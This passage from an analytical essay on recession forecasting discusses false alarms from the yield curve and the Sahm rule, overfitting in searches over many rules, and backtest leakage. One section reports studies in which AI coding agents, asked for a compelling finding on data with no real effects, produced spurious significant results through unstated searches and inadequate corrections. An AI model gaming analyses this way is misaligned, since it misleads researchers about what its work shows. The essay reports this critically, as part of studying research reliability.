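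The model's other figures should have raised doubts at the time. It gave a 25% chance of a recession within ten months and 73% within eleven. With the 100% for twelve months, these imply a 48% chance that the recession would begin in the eleventh month and 27% in the twelfth. Nothing in the record of economic forecasting supports putting a 75% probability on two particular months almost a year away. At the postwar base rate, the chance that a recession begins in any given pair of months is under 3%.

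A single failed forecast is usually weak evidence against a forecaster, but it is strong evidence against a claim of certainty. Suppose the 100% from Bloomberg's model was rounded up from 99.5%. The model then gave "no recession" a probability of 0.5%, while someone who knew only the base rate would have given it about 85%. That is a likelihood ratio of 170 to 1 against the model's stated probability. The surveyed economists gave "no recession" 40%, so the ratio against them is only about 2 to 1. The risk of recession may still have been higher than usual, but the failure shows that the model was wrong to put it at 100%.

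These failures were not independent. The yield spread is one of the ten components of the leading index, and Treasury yields were among the inputs to Bloomberg's model, according to Fortune (2022). Many of the surveyed economists were presumably watching the yield curve too. Someone who counted four separate warnings in late 2022 counted some of the same evidence several times. An AI model trained on the standard series would also use much of that evidence, so its agreement with the older signals would add less evidence than it appears to.

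### The Sahm rule in 2024

The Sahm rule relies on unemployment, so its false alarm was a more separate event. In symbols, if $u_t$ is the unemployment rate in month $t$, the three-month average is

$$\bar u_t = \frac{u_t + u_{t-1} + u_{t-2}}{3},$$

and the rule's reading is

$$S_t = \bar u_t - \min(\bar u_{t-1}, \bar u_{t-2}, \dots, \bar u_{t-12}).$$

In July 2024 the average was about 4.13% and the low was 3.60%, so $S_t$ was 0.53, just above the threshold of 0.5.

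The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) found that the rule had given its signal by the fourth month of each of the nine recessions since 1960. It had also signalled shortly before two of them, and once, in November 1976, without a recession. The report cautioned that the sample was small and that no theory requires a half-point threshold.

Most of the Sahm rule's record of nine recessions out of nine is in-sample fit, because Sahm devised the rule in 2019. Its live record is much less impressive. The rule signaled the only recession since then, in 2020, but unemployment rose so sharply that almost any rule based on it would have done the same. Its next signal, in 2024, was a false alarm.

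In an article published on 29 July 2024, when the reading was 0.43, Sahm told Fortune (2024) that the rule was probably overstating the weakness of the labour market. She reasoned that the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of workers, and that new job seekers raise the unemployment rate even if nobody loses a job. Fortune quoted her as saying "This time really could be different" when the rule was triggered four days later.

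Because she gave this explanation in advance, it deserves more weight than one found afterwards, but it accounted for only part of the rise in unemployment. The Congressional Research Service noted that people who had lost jobs made up almost two-thirds of the past year's increase, and people entering or re-entering the labour force about one-third. Her remarks also complicate the scoring. If she may overrule her formula, her judgement and the formula have to be scored separately, and in 2024 her judgement was better.

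### What a repair can prove

After the yield curve failed as a recession signal, Chinn and Laurent Ferrara looked for what it had left out. Chinn summarised their 2026 paper, *Missing Recessions*, on Econbrowser. They measured how well a model fitted past recessions on a scale where 0 means no better than a constant probability and 1 means a perfect fit. A model using only the yield spread scored 0.33 on data from before 2020 and 0.26 when they added the years since.

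They then tried adding other variables. An estimate of the term premium, the extra return that investors want for holding long-term bonds, made little difference. Adding expected changes in unemployment lowered the recession probability for 2024 to below 40%, but that model missed the 2008–09 recession and its fit was hardly better. Adding the debt service ratio, the share of income that households and businesses spend on interest and repayments, raised the fit to 0.57. This model caught the recessions of 1990–91 and 2008–09 and gave no false alarm in 2024.

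A typical model of this kind has the form

$$P(\text{recession in month } t+12) = \Phi(\alpha + \beta \cdot \text{spread}_t + \gamma \cdot \text{debt service ratio}_t),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the sum into a probability and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights that best fit the past. The economic idea is plausible: an inverted curve may be more dangerous when borrowers are already stretched.

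But a better fit after such a search is weak evidence by itself. Chinn and Ferrara knew that no recession had come in 2024, and any variable that happened to be at a reassuring level in those years would have improved the fit. In *Why has the inverted yield curve failed?*, the pseudonymous blogger New Deal democrat (2024) had already objected to an earlier version of the repair. He was wary of "just so" indicators that are fitted to past events without a justification in economic fundamentals or a testable prediction.

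Chinn and Ferrara answer this objection well by estimating the model only on data from before 2020, so the result for 2024 can't have influenced the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. That version signalled the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09 and still signalled none for 2024. It missed the pandemic recession, as almost any model would.

It could still have influenced the choice of variable. Here too the authors have a partial defence, because Claudio Borio and colleagues had proposed the ratio as a recession predictor before the pandemic. Chinn and Ferrara had also tested it in *The Predictive Power of the Term Spread and Financial Variables* (2024) and found that it often improved the fit. But by then the curve had been inverted for more than a year without a recession, and the ratio was one of several candidates, along with foreign yield spreads and indexes of financial conditions.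 The pre-2020 estimate shows that someone who had chosen the ratio in 2019 would have avoided the false alarm, but not that anyone had a good reason at the time to choose it over the others.

In *Does the Yield Curve Still Predict Recessions?*, Mufan Chen of the University of Wisconsin estimated models for eight countries on data up to 2021 and scored their forecasts from 2022 to early 2026. Adding the debt service ratio improved the Brier score in Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, and worsened it in France, Germany and Japan. If the ratio were useless and each country's result were a coin toss, five or more of the eight scores would still improve 36% of the time. The German result also fits poorly with Chinn and Ferrara's report that the ratio explains the missing recession in Germany as well as in the United States.

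Even Chen's American result does not show whether the repaired model would still catch a recession. The test period contained no recession, so any change that lowered the probabilities was bound to improve the score.

The repair predicts that inversions lead to recessions mainly when debt service is high, and that prediction could fail. The 2022–24 episode can't fully count as a test because it prompted the search for the repair, but the next inversion will be one if the formula is unchanged by then. The same applies to Zandi's Vicious Cycle Index, a variant of the Sahm rule that he devised after the original gave its false alarm.

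### Why forecasters fail, and whether AI would do better

An and colleagues discuss three kinds of explanation for missed recessions: too little information, poor incentives and slow updating. All three can be true at once, but they have different implications for AI.

Economists may miss recessions because they lack information, since data arrive late and some recessions follow shocks that nobody can foresee. An and colleagues tested whether currency and debt crises explained the poor forecasts by excluding the recessions that followed them, but forecasts of the remaining recessions were just as poor. If the available data contain no sign of a coming recession, an AI model trained on those data will miss it too. AI can help only where the data contain signs that economists overlook, such as a combination of indicators or a change of tone in company reports.

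Incentives could also explain the failures. A false alarm may hurt an economist's reputation more than a correct call would help it, and Loungani told Bloomberg News that missing a recession rarely ends a career. The same article mentions groupthink, since a forecaster who is wrong along with everyone else is safe. But An and colleagues found that economists also miss booms. In December of a boom year, their forecasts for that year were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Fear of announcing bad news would not explain this, and An and colleagues take it as some evidence that economists lacked information.

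If incentives are the problem, a statistical model has an advantage because it has no career to protect. But its makers may favour bold calls, since a dramatic warning attracts attention to a new product. Language models also learn from text that includes many economists' forecasts, so they could reproduce the profession's caution even without its incentives. One way to check is to measure how closely the models' errors follow those of the consensus, as An and colleagues did for the IMF.

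Slow updating seems the easiest fault for AI to correct, since a computer can recalculate its forecast from scratch whenever new data arrive, but the gain may be modest. In An and colleagues' data, earlier revisions accounted for only about 18% of the variation in later ones, so most of the later revisions reflected new information. Fast updating can also produce false alarms. Bloomberg's published recession probability rose from 0% in early 2022 to 38% in July and 100% in October, but the recession did not come.

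A different explanation is that policy prevents the recessions that economists can foresee. The economist Scott Sumner argued on Econlib in October 2023 that if the Federal Reserve could predict a recession, it would usually prevent it. He compared economists to structural engineers, whose job is to keep bridges standing rather than to predict their collapse. If he is right, the recessions that still happen are mostly ones that nobody foresaw, and a warning that the Fed acts on will look like a false alarm. An AI method's record might therefore look worse as the method improved and policymakers came to trust it more.

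This argument can excuse any false alarm, so it needs evidence in each case. It fits 2022–23 poorly, because the Fed kept raising interest rates until July 2023 instead of cutting them to prevent a recession. Forecasters who rely on it could state the condition in advance, for example "a recession will begin by December 2027 unless the Fed cuts interest rates by at least one percentage point". Such a forecast would go unscored if the Fed made the cut, but could otherwise be proved wrong.

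## Why a perfect fit to past recessions is easy to obtain

Chinn and Ferrara tried a handful of variables to improve recession forecasts based on the yield curve. A computer can try a hundred thousand rules, and because the US has had only twelve recessions since 1948, some of those rules may fit every recession by luck. This is called overfitting, which means that a rule matches chance features of past data that will not recur.

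The number of possible warning rules grows quickly. A 2014 study by the economist Serena Ng, according to Michaillat, used 132 economic series, or about 1,500 counting their values from earlier months. Trying 20 thresholds on each of the 1,500 gives 30,000 rules like "warn when this series passes that value". There are about 450 million rules that combine two series, each with its own threshold.

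### Ten perfect rules out of ten thousand

Suppose a worthless rule has a 1-in-1,000 chance of matching every past recession without a false alarm. Someone who tests one such rule will almost certainly see it fail. Someone who tests 10,000 independent ones should expect

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 10$$

perfect records, and the chance of finding at least one is $1 - 0.999^{10{,}000}$, or more than 99.99%. Even 693 rules give an even chance. In practice many rules are small variations on one another. The expected number of perfect ones is still ten, but they come in clusters, so a search might turn up none or a hundred near-copies. A hundred perfect variants of one formula are therefore not a hundred confirmations of it.

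A rule that warned in randomly chosen years would have less than one chance in a trillion of matching all 78 years from 1948 to 2025. But people usually search among series that move with the business cycle, such as unemployment, and even a poor rule based on one of these has a much better chance. If it gets each cycle (an expansion and the recession that ends it) right only 56% of the time, its chance of getting twelve in a row right is $0.56^{12}$, or about 1 in 1,000. Such a rule will fail in nearly half of all future cycles.

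A perfect fit is still evidence. A good rule that gets 95% of cycles right has a 54% chance of a perfect record over twelve cycles, more than 500 times the chance for a poor rule. The probability that a rule with a perfect record is good also depends on how common good rules were among those tried.

| Good rules among those tried | Chance that a perfect rule is a good one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 98% |
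| 1 in 100 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

Someone who tests ten carefully chosen rules may be near the top of this table, while someone who has a computer try every combination is probably near the bottom.

### A hundred thousand indicators from two series

Michaillat's work on detecting recessions shows how such a search goes in practice. He uses only two series, the unemployment rate and the vacancy rate (job openings as a share of the labour force), but he processes them in many ways. He varies how much to smooth them, how far back to look for the last low or high, whether to measure changes in points or percent, and how to combine the two. The October 2026 version of his paper has 95,832 indicators. The one that his procedure now selects is

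$$i_t = \min\left(\bar u_t - u^{\min}_t,\; v^{\max}_t - \bar v_t\right),$$

where $\bar u_t$ and $\bar v_t$ are the smoothed unemployment and vacancy rates, $u^{\min}_t$ is the lowest unemployment rate of the past eight months and $v^{\max}_t$ the highest vacancy rate. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two changes, the indicator rises only when both rates get worse.

Each indicator has two thresholds. The recession probability rises above zero when the indicator crosses the lower threshold (an early warning) and reaches 100% at the upper one (a final warning). Michaillat calls an indicator with its thresholds a perfect classifier if it misses no recession and gives no false alarm. Over 1929–2025, 1,028 of the 95,832 indicators yield a perfect classifier.

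That number depends heavily on what counts as a match. In a 2025 version of the paper, a classifier was perfect if it gave exactly fifteen signals between 1929 and 2021, the number of recessions in that period. By this standard, 65,952 of 69,212 indicators (95%) were perfect at some threshold. One of these classifiers gave its signals an average of 273 months (nearly 23 years) before the recessions. Michaillat didn't use that one because he then selected for consistent timing. The October 2026 version requires correctly timed signals from the start, and only 1,521 of the 95,832 indicators pass on data up to 2021.

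All 1,028 perfect classifiers fit the past equally well, so nobody can choose between them by fit. Michaillat compared 34 other ways of choosing, such as picking the classifier with the earliest first warnings or the one with the earliest final warnings. He cut the data at seven dates, used each method to choose a classifier from the data before the cut, and scored that classifier on the episode that followed. Scores are in probability-months, and lower is better. In an episode without a recession, a month with a recession probability of 100% adds one point, and a month at 50% adds half a point.

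Choosing the classifier with the earliest final warnings did best, with an average of 3.7. The seven methods based on early first warnings took the last seven places, and the worst averaged 7.9. This makes sense because a classifier that warned very early in the past probably reacts to small changes, which also occur without recessions. The result is awkward for the field because economists often promote a new rule by how quickly it would have detected past recessions. Michaillat gives an example from his own earlier work with Emmanuel Saez.

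But the ranking depends heavily on one episode, the labour-market slowdown of 2023–24. Before it, the methods based on early first warnings ranked in the middle. The worst of them scored 23 on the slowdown, which raised its average from 5.4 to 7.9.

### Six recessions and one false alarm

Michaillat also simulated how his whole procedure would have performed from January 1978. At each stage, the simulation used only earlier data to rank the selection methods and pick a classifier.

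| Episode | First month | Early warning | Final warning | NBER announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 recession | Feb 1980 | Feb 1980 | Jun 1980 | Jun 1980 |
| 1981–82 recession | Aug 1981 | Nov 1981 | Jun 1982 | Jan 1982 |
| 1990–91 recession | Aug 1990 | Aug 1990 | Nov 1990 | Apr 1991 |
| 2001 recession | Apr 2001 | Apr 2001 | Jul 2001 | Nov 2001 |
| 2008–09 recession | Jan 2008 | Apr 2008 | Aug 2008 | Dec 2008 |
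| 2020 recession | Mar 2020 | Apr 2020 | May 2020 | Jun 2020 |
| 2023–24 slowdown | – | Oct 2023 | Jul 2024 | – |

The early warnings came 5.2 months before the NBER's announcements on average, and the final warnings 1.5 months before. The one false alarm was serious, because the probability reached 100% in July 2024.

The later record of the perfect classifiers is good evidence that they were more than lucky. Of the 1,974 that were perfect on data up to 1984, 1,917 were still perfect thirty years and three recessions later. If each had been a poor rule with a 56% chance of staying perfect through each cycle, only about 350 would have remained. But they all use the same two series, so they tend to succeed and fail together, and their record is closer to one rule passing three tests than to thousands of separate tests. The number still perfect then fell to 1,521 after the pandemic and 1,028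 after the slowdown.

The slowdown also eliminated the classifier that the procedure had used since 1995, because no pair of thresholds could separate the slowdown from the recessions. Its replacement would also have given an early warning if the procedure had selected it in 2022, because its lower threshold was then 0.35 percentage points and its indicator peaked at 0.47 during the slowdown. Retraining raised the lower threshold to 0.47, just enough to exclude the episode. The upper threshold is 0.53, so 0.06 points now separate the most recession-like slowdown from the mildest recession. The new classifier shows 0% throughout 2023–24, but Michaillat notes that this is true by construction.

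If a procedure discards every classifier that fails, any that remain will have a perfect record. Michaillat had said in advance that he would do this. In a guest post on Econbrowser, *Recession Detection Along the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (2025), he wrote that if no recession had occurred, he could retrain the algorithm and eliminate the classifiers that had been wrong. He added that economists would then have learned that detecting recessions from labour-market data is harder than they had thought.

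### Different answers from perfect classifiers

The first 2025 version, *Early and Accurate Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier*, gave a 71% probability that the United States was in recession in May 2025. Michaillat wrote in the guest post that the conditions of a recession were "already here". A later version, *Recession Detection Using Classifiers on the Anticipation-Precision Frontier* (2025), searched hundreds of millions of classifiers and gave 64% for September. The October 2026 version gives much lower figures for the same months.

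| Version and classifier | Fitted to data up to | May 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2025 version, average of seven | 2021 | 71% | – |
| Later 2025 version, average of several | 2021 | – | 64% |
| October 2026 version, classifier in use since 1995 | 2021 | 0% | 12% |
| October 2026 version, current classifier | 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Every classifier behind these figures matched all fifteen recessions from 1929 to 2021 without a false alarm. The classifiers come from one author and use the same two data series, yet their recession probabilities for 2025 range from 0% to 71%. The NBER has dated no recession in that year. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* reports near-zero probabilities for 2022–2025 from a copy of Michaillat's method, which kept two of 137,457 perfect classifiers.

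The first 2025 version gave a recession probability for May 2025 of 58% when fitted to data up to 2004, 83% with data up to 1984 and 25% with data up to 1964. The estimates varied this widely even though each fit had detected every recession between the end of its data and 2021, with no false alarms.

Michaillat checked for overfitting in 2025 with a placebo test. Fifteen US first ladies died between 1929 and 2021, which matches the number of recessions, so he looked for classifiers whose signals matched the dates of their deaths. None came close, and he concluded that the algorithm did not overfit. The test shows that two labour-market series cannot be made to fit just any list of dates, but it cannot show that the search put the thresholds in the right place, because a classifier with a badly placed threshold would also fail to predict the deaths.

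The simulated procedure of 1978 selected from a menu that Michaillat wrote decades later, when, as he admits, he had seen the full history. The menu included taking the smaller of two changes, which he and Saez had already found to work well on past recessions. The 34 selection methods come from the version he wrote after the earlier versions had produced their alarm. Hindsight could therefore have shaped the menu, even though the simulation protects against using hindsight to pick from it.

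### What an AI assistant changes

Michaillat reported the size of his search, but most authors publish only the rule they kept. With a coding assistant, trying another variant takes one more sentence of instruction, or none if the assistant explores by itself. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports that 39% of economists in a survey from early 2026 said they regularly used such tools.

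Gunsilius and colleagues gave four AI agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test of a single hypothesis fixed in advance would be statistically significant 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results from 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. Some agents corrected their results for the number of tests, but the corrections were inadequate because the agents had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data. An assistant's assurance that it has accounted for its own search is therefore weak evidence that its finding is real.

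*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports more reassuring evidence from two agents told to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The results may differ from those of the first experiment because these agents were given a hypothesis, while the earlier agents could decide what to look for. Someone who builds a recession rule has a fixed target, the NBER's dates, but can choose the series, lags and thresholds. That seems closer to the first experiment's open-ended search, though neither experiment tested recession rules.

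### Correcting for the search

The simplest correction divides the usual 5% standard by the number of rules tried. For one rule fixed in advance, six correct cycles in a row are enough to reject the poor rule, which has a 56% chance of being correct in each cycle, since $0.56^6 \approx 0.03$. For the best of 10,000 rules, the standard becomes 0.05/10,000, or 1 in 200,000. Meeting it takes 22 correct cycles in a row, ten more cycles than the United States has had since 1948. David Bailey and colleagues applied similar reasoning to investment strategies. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes their minimum backtest length, which is meant to control the risk of false discoveries from excessive searching.

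Dividing by the number of rules is too harsh when many of them are near-copies. The econometrician Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, allows for this. The analyst measures each rule's average lead over a benchmark, such as always stating the base rate. She then creates many artificial histories by resampling stretches of the real one. In each, she calculates how far every rule's average lead exceeds its lead in the real history, and records the largest excess. These maximums show how large the best rule's lead would be through luck alone. If they often match or exceed the real winner's lead, that lead is weak evidence of skill. Near-copies barely raise the maximums because their results rise and fall together in the artificial histories. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) explains that Peter Hansen later refined the test to make it better at detecting a rule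 that really is superior.

Bailey and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the probability that a search has overfitted. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) applies their method to trading strategies devised by a language model. It divides the history into 16 blocks, which can be split into two halves of eight in 12,870 ways. For each split, it finds the strategy that did best in one half and checks its rank in the other. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which that strategy ranks at or below the median in the other half. If performance in one half doesn't predict performance in the other, this share will be about 50%. For recession forecasts, the estimate would be very imprecise because each half would contain only about six recessions.

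White's test and Bailey's both need the results of every rule tried, including the discarded ones. Few authors could supply these, and *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) points out that it is hard to know which of an analyst's looks at the data count as tests. An economist who glances at a chart of unemployment and decides not to bother with housing permits has arguably tested something, as have the colleagues whose failed rules persuaded her to try a different one.

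An AI assistant can help here, because software can record everything it does. The trading study logs every strategy that the language model tries and uses that log in its corrections. An economist who gave an assistant the same instruction could publish the full count along with the rule.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that needs no count. They rerun the agent many times on random parts of the data and observe how often it chooses the same analysis again. If $p$ is the reported p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong when there is no effect, the corrected value is

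$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \lambda p, \qquad \lambda = \frac{P(\text{agent chooses this analysis} \mid \text{result at least this strong})}{P(\text{agent chooses this analysis})}.$$

In one application, the AI model GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result looked favourable, even though it had tried to limit its own search. Correcting for this would raise a p-value of 0.03 to 0.07, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

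This method would be hard to use on recession rules because it relies on large samples, and random parts of a history with a dozen recessions would contain very few of them. It also assumes that the user wrote the instructions without reacting to the results. That excludes Zandi's weekend with Claude Code, because his part in the work can't be rerun.

### Whether simple rules escape the problem

Defenders of simple rules can reply that a formula with few parts and an economic reason behind it has little room to overfit. The table of good and poor rules supports them. A sound rationale raises the share of good rules among those tried, and if that share is 1 in 10, a perfect fit is strong evidence that a rule is good. A narrow search can also fail to find a perfect fit. None of the indicators Michaillat built from unemployment alone gave correctly timed warnings of all fifteen recessions since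 1929.

Even a simple formula can be the best of many that were tried. Rules like Sahm's compare the average unemployment rate with its recent low. Averages over 1 to 12 months, lows over the past 1 to 24 months and 15 possible thresholds give 4,320 such rules, all equally simple and with the same rationale.

The GDP study shows how badly a simple rule can fail on new data. Using data up to 2004, its procedure selected a single classifier, which signalled a recession when smoothed GDP was about 0.09% below its recent peak. In that data, the classifier detected ten recessions about a month after they began, with a standard deviation of one month. From 2005 to 2025, it gave four false alarms. Its timing in the earlier data had been more consistent than that of either classifier later chosen from the full history.

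The Sahm rule, Michaillat and Saez's simple rule based on the smaller of two changes, and the classifier from Michaillat's large search all gave false alarms in 2023–24. Overfitting may not have been the main cause. Michaillat notes that the labour market cooled from about two vacancies per unemployed person to one, which he regards as full employment. Earlier recessions offered little evidence on how these rules should treat a fall from such an unusually high ratio. A simple rule is less likely to fit accidents of the past, but simplicity does not protect it when the economy does something new.

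An economic rationale is most convincing when someone states it in advance, as Sahm did with her explanation in 2024. An assistant that can produce thousands of formulas can also write a plausible rationale for whichever one fits best.

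## Backtests: what they must exclude and what they have found

Withholding some past recessions when fitting a method, as Michaillat did in his simulation starting in 1978, tests it better than fitting it to all of them. Such a backtest is easy to run, but it is hard to keep out later information, which can enter through revised figures, neighbouring months of the same recession, recession dates that the NBER had not yet announced, and the researcher's memory of events.

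### Four grades of evaluation

Diebold (2022), in *Real-Time Real Economic Activity*, ranks evaluations of economic forecasts in four grades, from the least to the most realistic.

| Evaluation | Months used to fit the model | Economic figures | What still leaks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample, revised data | All months, including the test months | As later revised | Outcomes, revisions, hindsight about methods |
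| Expanding sample, revised data | Only earlier months | As later revised | Revisions, hindsight about methods |
| Expanding sample, data vintages | Only earlier months | As published at the time | Hindsight about methods |
| Forecasts recorded at the time | Whatever the forecaster used | As published at the time | Nothing, if all the forecasts are on record |

With an expanding sample, the researcher fits the model on data up to, say, December 1989, forecasts from there, then adds a month of data and repeats. This keeps later months out of the fit, but not later revisions to the months already in it. Suppose the first report for a month shows 50,000 new jobs, and a revision a year later turns that into a loss of 30,000. A model tested on the revised figure gets a sign of weakness that no forecaster had at the time. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* cites earlier research in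 which some recessions appeared or disappeared as statisticians revised GDP.

A data vintage is a series as it stood on a given date, so a backtest that uses vintages excludes later revisions. Diebold argues that even this kind of backtest, which many economists treat as the gold standard, gives the model knowledge that forecasters lacked at the time. Economists learn from each recession which indicators to add or drop and how to treat extreme values, and a model designed today reflects those lessons even when its data stop in 2007. Backtests also leave out the software bugs and late data releases that real forecasters face. Hindsight is a bigger problem with language models, because their training text describes the recessions in the test.

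Only forecasts recorded at the time avoid all this, and long records are rare. Diebold uses the record of the ADS index of business conditions, which he helped create. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has published and archived the index about eight times a month since December 2008. At the end of May 2020, the published index still showed a dismal economy. The late June version, which included better employment figures, showed that growth had resumed in early or mid-May. Anyone who tested the index on the June version would conclude that it had shown the recovery weeks earlier than it actually did.

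### How shuffled months inflate a score

Machine-learning researchers often test a model by cross-validation. They divide the examples at random into, say, five groups, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. This works when the examples are unrelated, but months in the same recession are related.

October 2008 fell in the middle of a recession that lasted 18 months. A random division into five puts about 14 of those months in the training data and about four in the test data. If October is a test month, the chance that September and November are both test months is only about $0.2^2 = 4\%$. In the other 96% of cases, the training data include at least one of them, labelled "recession". Unemployment, production and interest rates usually change little from one month to the next, so a random forest will tend to group October with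 its neighbours and classify it as a recession month. The model can get October right by matching it to September or November, without learning anything from earlier recessions that would help with a new one. A forecaster in October 2008 had no November figures, and the NBER did not announce until December that the recession had begun.

The leak is even larger when the model forecasts whether a recession will occur at any time in the next twelve months, because the forecast periods of neighbouring months then overlap.

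Puglia and Tucker measured the effect in *Machine Learning, the Treasury Yield Curve and Recession Forecasting* (2020). They applied six methods to 106 combinations of nine indicators, using monthly data from 1972 onward. They first tested the models in time order. They divided the data into seven business cycles, trained each model on the first three and tested it on the fourth, then trained it on the first four and tested it on the fifth, and so on. They then repeated the test with the months shuffled. The table gives each method's average accuracy.

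| Method | Months in order | Months shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 87.8% | 91.1% | 3.3 points |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 92.0% | 5.3 points |
| LightGBM | 86.5% | 92.8% | 6.3 points |
| XGBoost | 86.3% | 92.5% | 6.2 points |
| Random forest | 85.4% | 92.6% | 7.2 points |
| Support-vector machine | 85.4% | 92.1% | 6.7 points |

Probit, a close relative of logistic regression, is the simplest of the six. LightGBM and XGBoost build decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. A support-vector machine separates the two kinds of month with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them.

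Shuffling the months raised every method's score but reversed the ranking, moving probit from first to last. This is probably because flexible methods are better at memorising individual months, which helps only if near-copies of those months appear in the test. Shuffling also hid the damage from useless indicators. When Puglia and Tucker added series that were mostly noise or near-duplicates, every method became less accurate in the ordered test, but only probit lost much accuracy in the shuffled test.

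Forecasting in chronological order does not always keep future information out of a backtest. Puglia and Tucker describe a hybrid approach in which researchers choose a model's settings, such as the maximum depth of its trees, by running shuffled tests on the whole data set, and then forecast in order. The settings therefore reflect data from after the forecast dates. An earlier study by Holopainen and Sarlin used a similar approach and found that machine learning outperformed conventional methods.

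Even the ordered scores can be misleading. The last of the four test cycles ran from 2009 to the end of the data in 2019 and contained no recession. The probit model was 97.7% accurate in that cycle, but a model that always predicted no recession would have been 100% accurate.

### An AUC above 0.99

Many papers report a score called AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen recession month a higher rating than a randomly chosen other month:

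$$\text{AUC} = P(\hat p_{\text{recession month}} > \hat p_{\text{other month}}),$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's rating and a tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order matters, so a model that said 2% in every recession month and 1% in every other month would have a perfect AUC.

Yazdani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Sequence Models for US Recession Prediction*, reports an out-of-sample AUC above 0.99 for a random forest and two other tree methods. Yazdani kept the months in order, but the training and test periods overlap. Training ran from January 1959 to March 2020 and the test from January 2007 to December 2024, so 159 of the 216 test months fell within the training period. Of the 20 recession months in the test, the tree models had trained on every one except April 2020.

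The paper discloses this and gives the strictly out-of-sample period as April 2020 to December 2024. But the headline figure comes from the overlapping period, so it mostly reflects in-sample fit. The random forest's AUC was 99.5% in the test and 99.3% in training, and models rarely do better on new data than on their training data. Yazdani's 2020 paper reported 94% for a random forest tested on 2007–2019. Yazdani attributes the rise to more indicators and the strong signal from the pandemic, but the overlap could also explain it.

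The results for 2020–2024 are more informative, although March 2020 was still in the training data. Those five years contain two recession months and 58 others, so there are 116 ways to pair a recession month with a non-recession month. XGBoost's AUC of 95.7% means that it gave the recession month the higher probability in 111 of those pairs. But it gave a recession probability above 50% in 18 months, and 16 of those were false alarms. The AUC was still high because it measures how the months ranked against each other, and both recession months were near the top.

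The paper also uses revised data, and Yazdani suggests using data vintages in future work. Its models estimate whether the economy is in recession in a given month from indicators for the month or two before, so the result is closer to detection than to a forecast.

### How the San Francisco Fed rebuilt past forecasts

The study by Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues is much stricter. They tested whether "soft" data on beliefs and mood add anything to "hard" data such as output, employment, prices and interest rates. Their soft data are six questions from the University of Michigan's consumer survey and three measures taken from text: a newspaper-based index of policy uncertainty, the tone of economic news, and the tone of the Federal Reserve's Beige Book reports on regional conditions.

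To rebuild the forecast for September 2007, for example, they used a database of more than 130 series as it stood at the end of that month, when the latest figures in most monthly series were for August. They sorted the series into real activity, housing, the yield curve, other financial indicators, inflation and soft data. They condensed each group into a few combined measures, giving more weight to the series that had best predicted recessions up to then.

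The researchers used a logistic regression to turn these measures into a probability, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. They set the strength of the penalty by trying different values on up to four recent three-year blocks of past data. For a six-month forecast made in September 2007, the model learned from examples no later than March 2007, because the six months after any later date had not yet ended. They repeated this procedure for every month from August 1999 to May 2026, using that month's data.

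The six-month forecasts could be graded up to November 2025, for a total of 316 months. In 43 of those months, the economy was in recession at some point in the following six months. The table counts a warning whenever the model's probability reached the cutoff. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the study's counts.

| Model | Cutoff | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
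|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard data | 25% | 17 | 26 | 17 | 50% | 6.3 |
| Soft data | 25% | 23 | 20 | 64 | 26% | 2.3 |
| Hard data | 50% | 6 | 37 | 8 | 43% | 4.8 |
| Soft data | 50% | 21 | 22 | 25 | 46% | 5.3 |

For hard data at the 25% cutoff, the ratio is

$$\frac{17/43}{17/273} \approx 6.3.$$

After a warning from that model, the chance of a recession within six months rose from the base rate of 14% to 50%, compared with 26% after a soft-data warning. At the 50% cutoff, however, soft data do slightly better, so which type of data looks more useful can depend on the cutoff.

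### Forty-three months, three recessions

The 43 target months come from only three recessions (13 from the 2001 recession, 23 from 2008–09 and seven from 2020), so they amount to far fewer than 43 independent tests. In 25 of those months the recession had already begun, so a model could get all 25 right without predicting the start of any recession.

The hard-data model gave low probabilities even during the 2001 recession, stayed near 20% in late 2007 and gave no warning before the 2020 recession. Most or all of its 17 hits must therefore have come after a recession had started. The soft-data model did better. Its probability rose before the 2001 recession and reached 66% by December 2007, the month before the next one began. It also missed the start of the 2020 recession, as expected of a model without information about a pandemic.

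A combined model, which used both kinds of data, gave very different readings from the other two.

| Forecast made in | Hard data | Soft data | Combined | Recession within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | 5% | 70% | 27% | No |
| September 2007 | 21% | 25% | 88% | Yes |
| December 2007 | 22% | 66% | 96% | Yes |
| July 2022 | Near 0% | 61% | 13% | No |

In 2022 consumers were pessimistic while employment and output held up, and their pessimism had little effect on the combined model's recession probability. Pessimism had more effect in 2003 and in September 2011, when probabilities of 27% and 28% were false alarms at the 25% cutoff. The probability reached 47% in April 2025, and the NBER has dated no recession in the months that followed.

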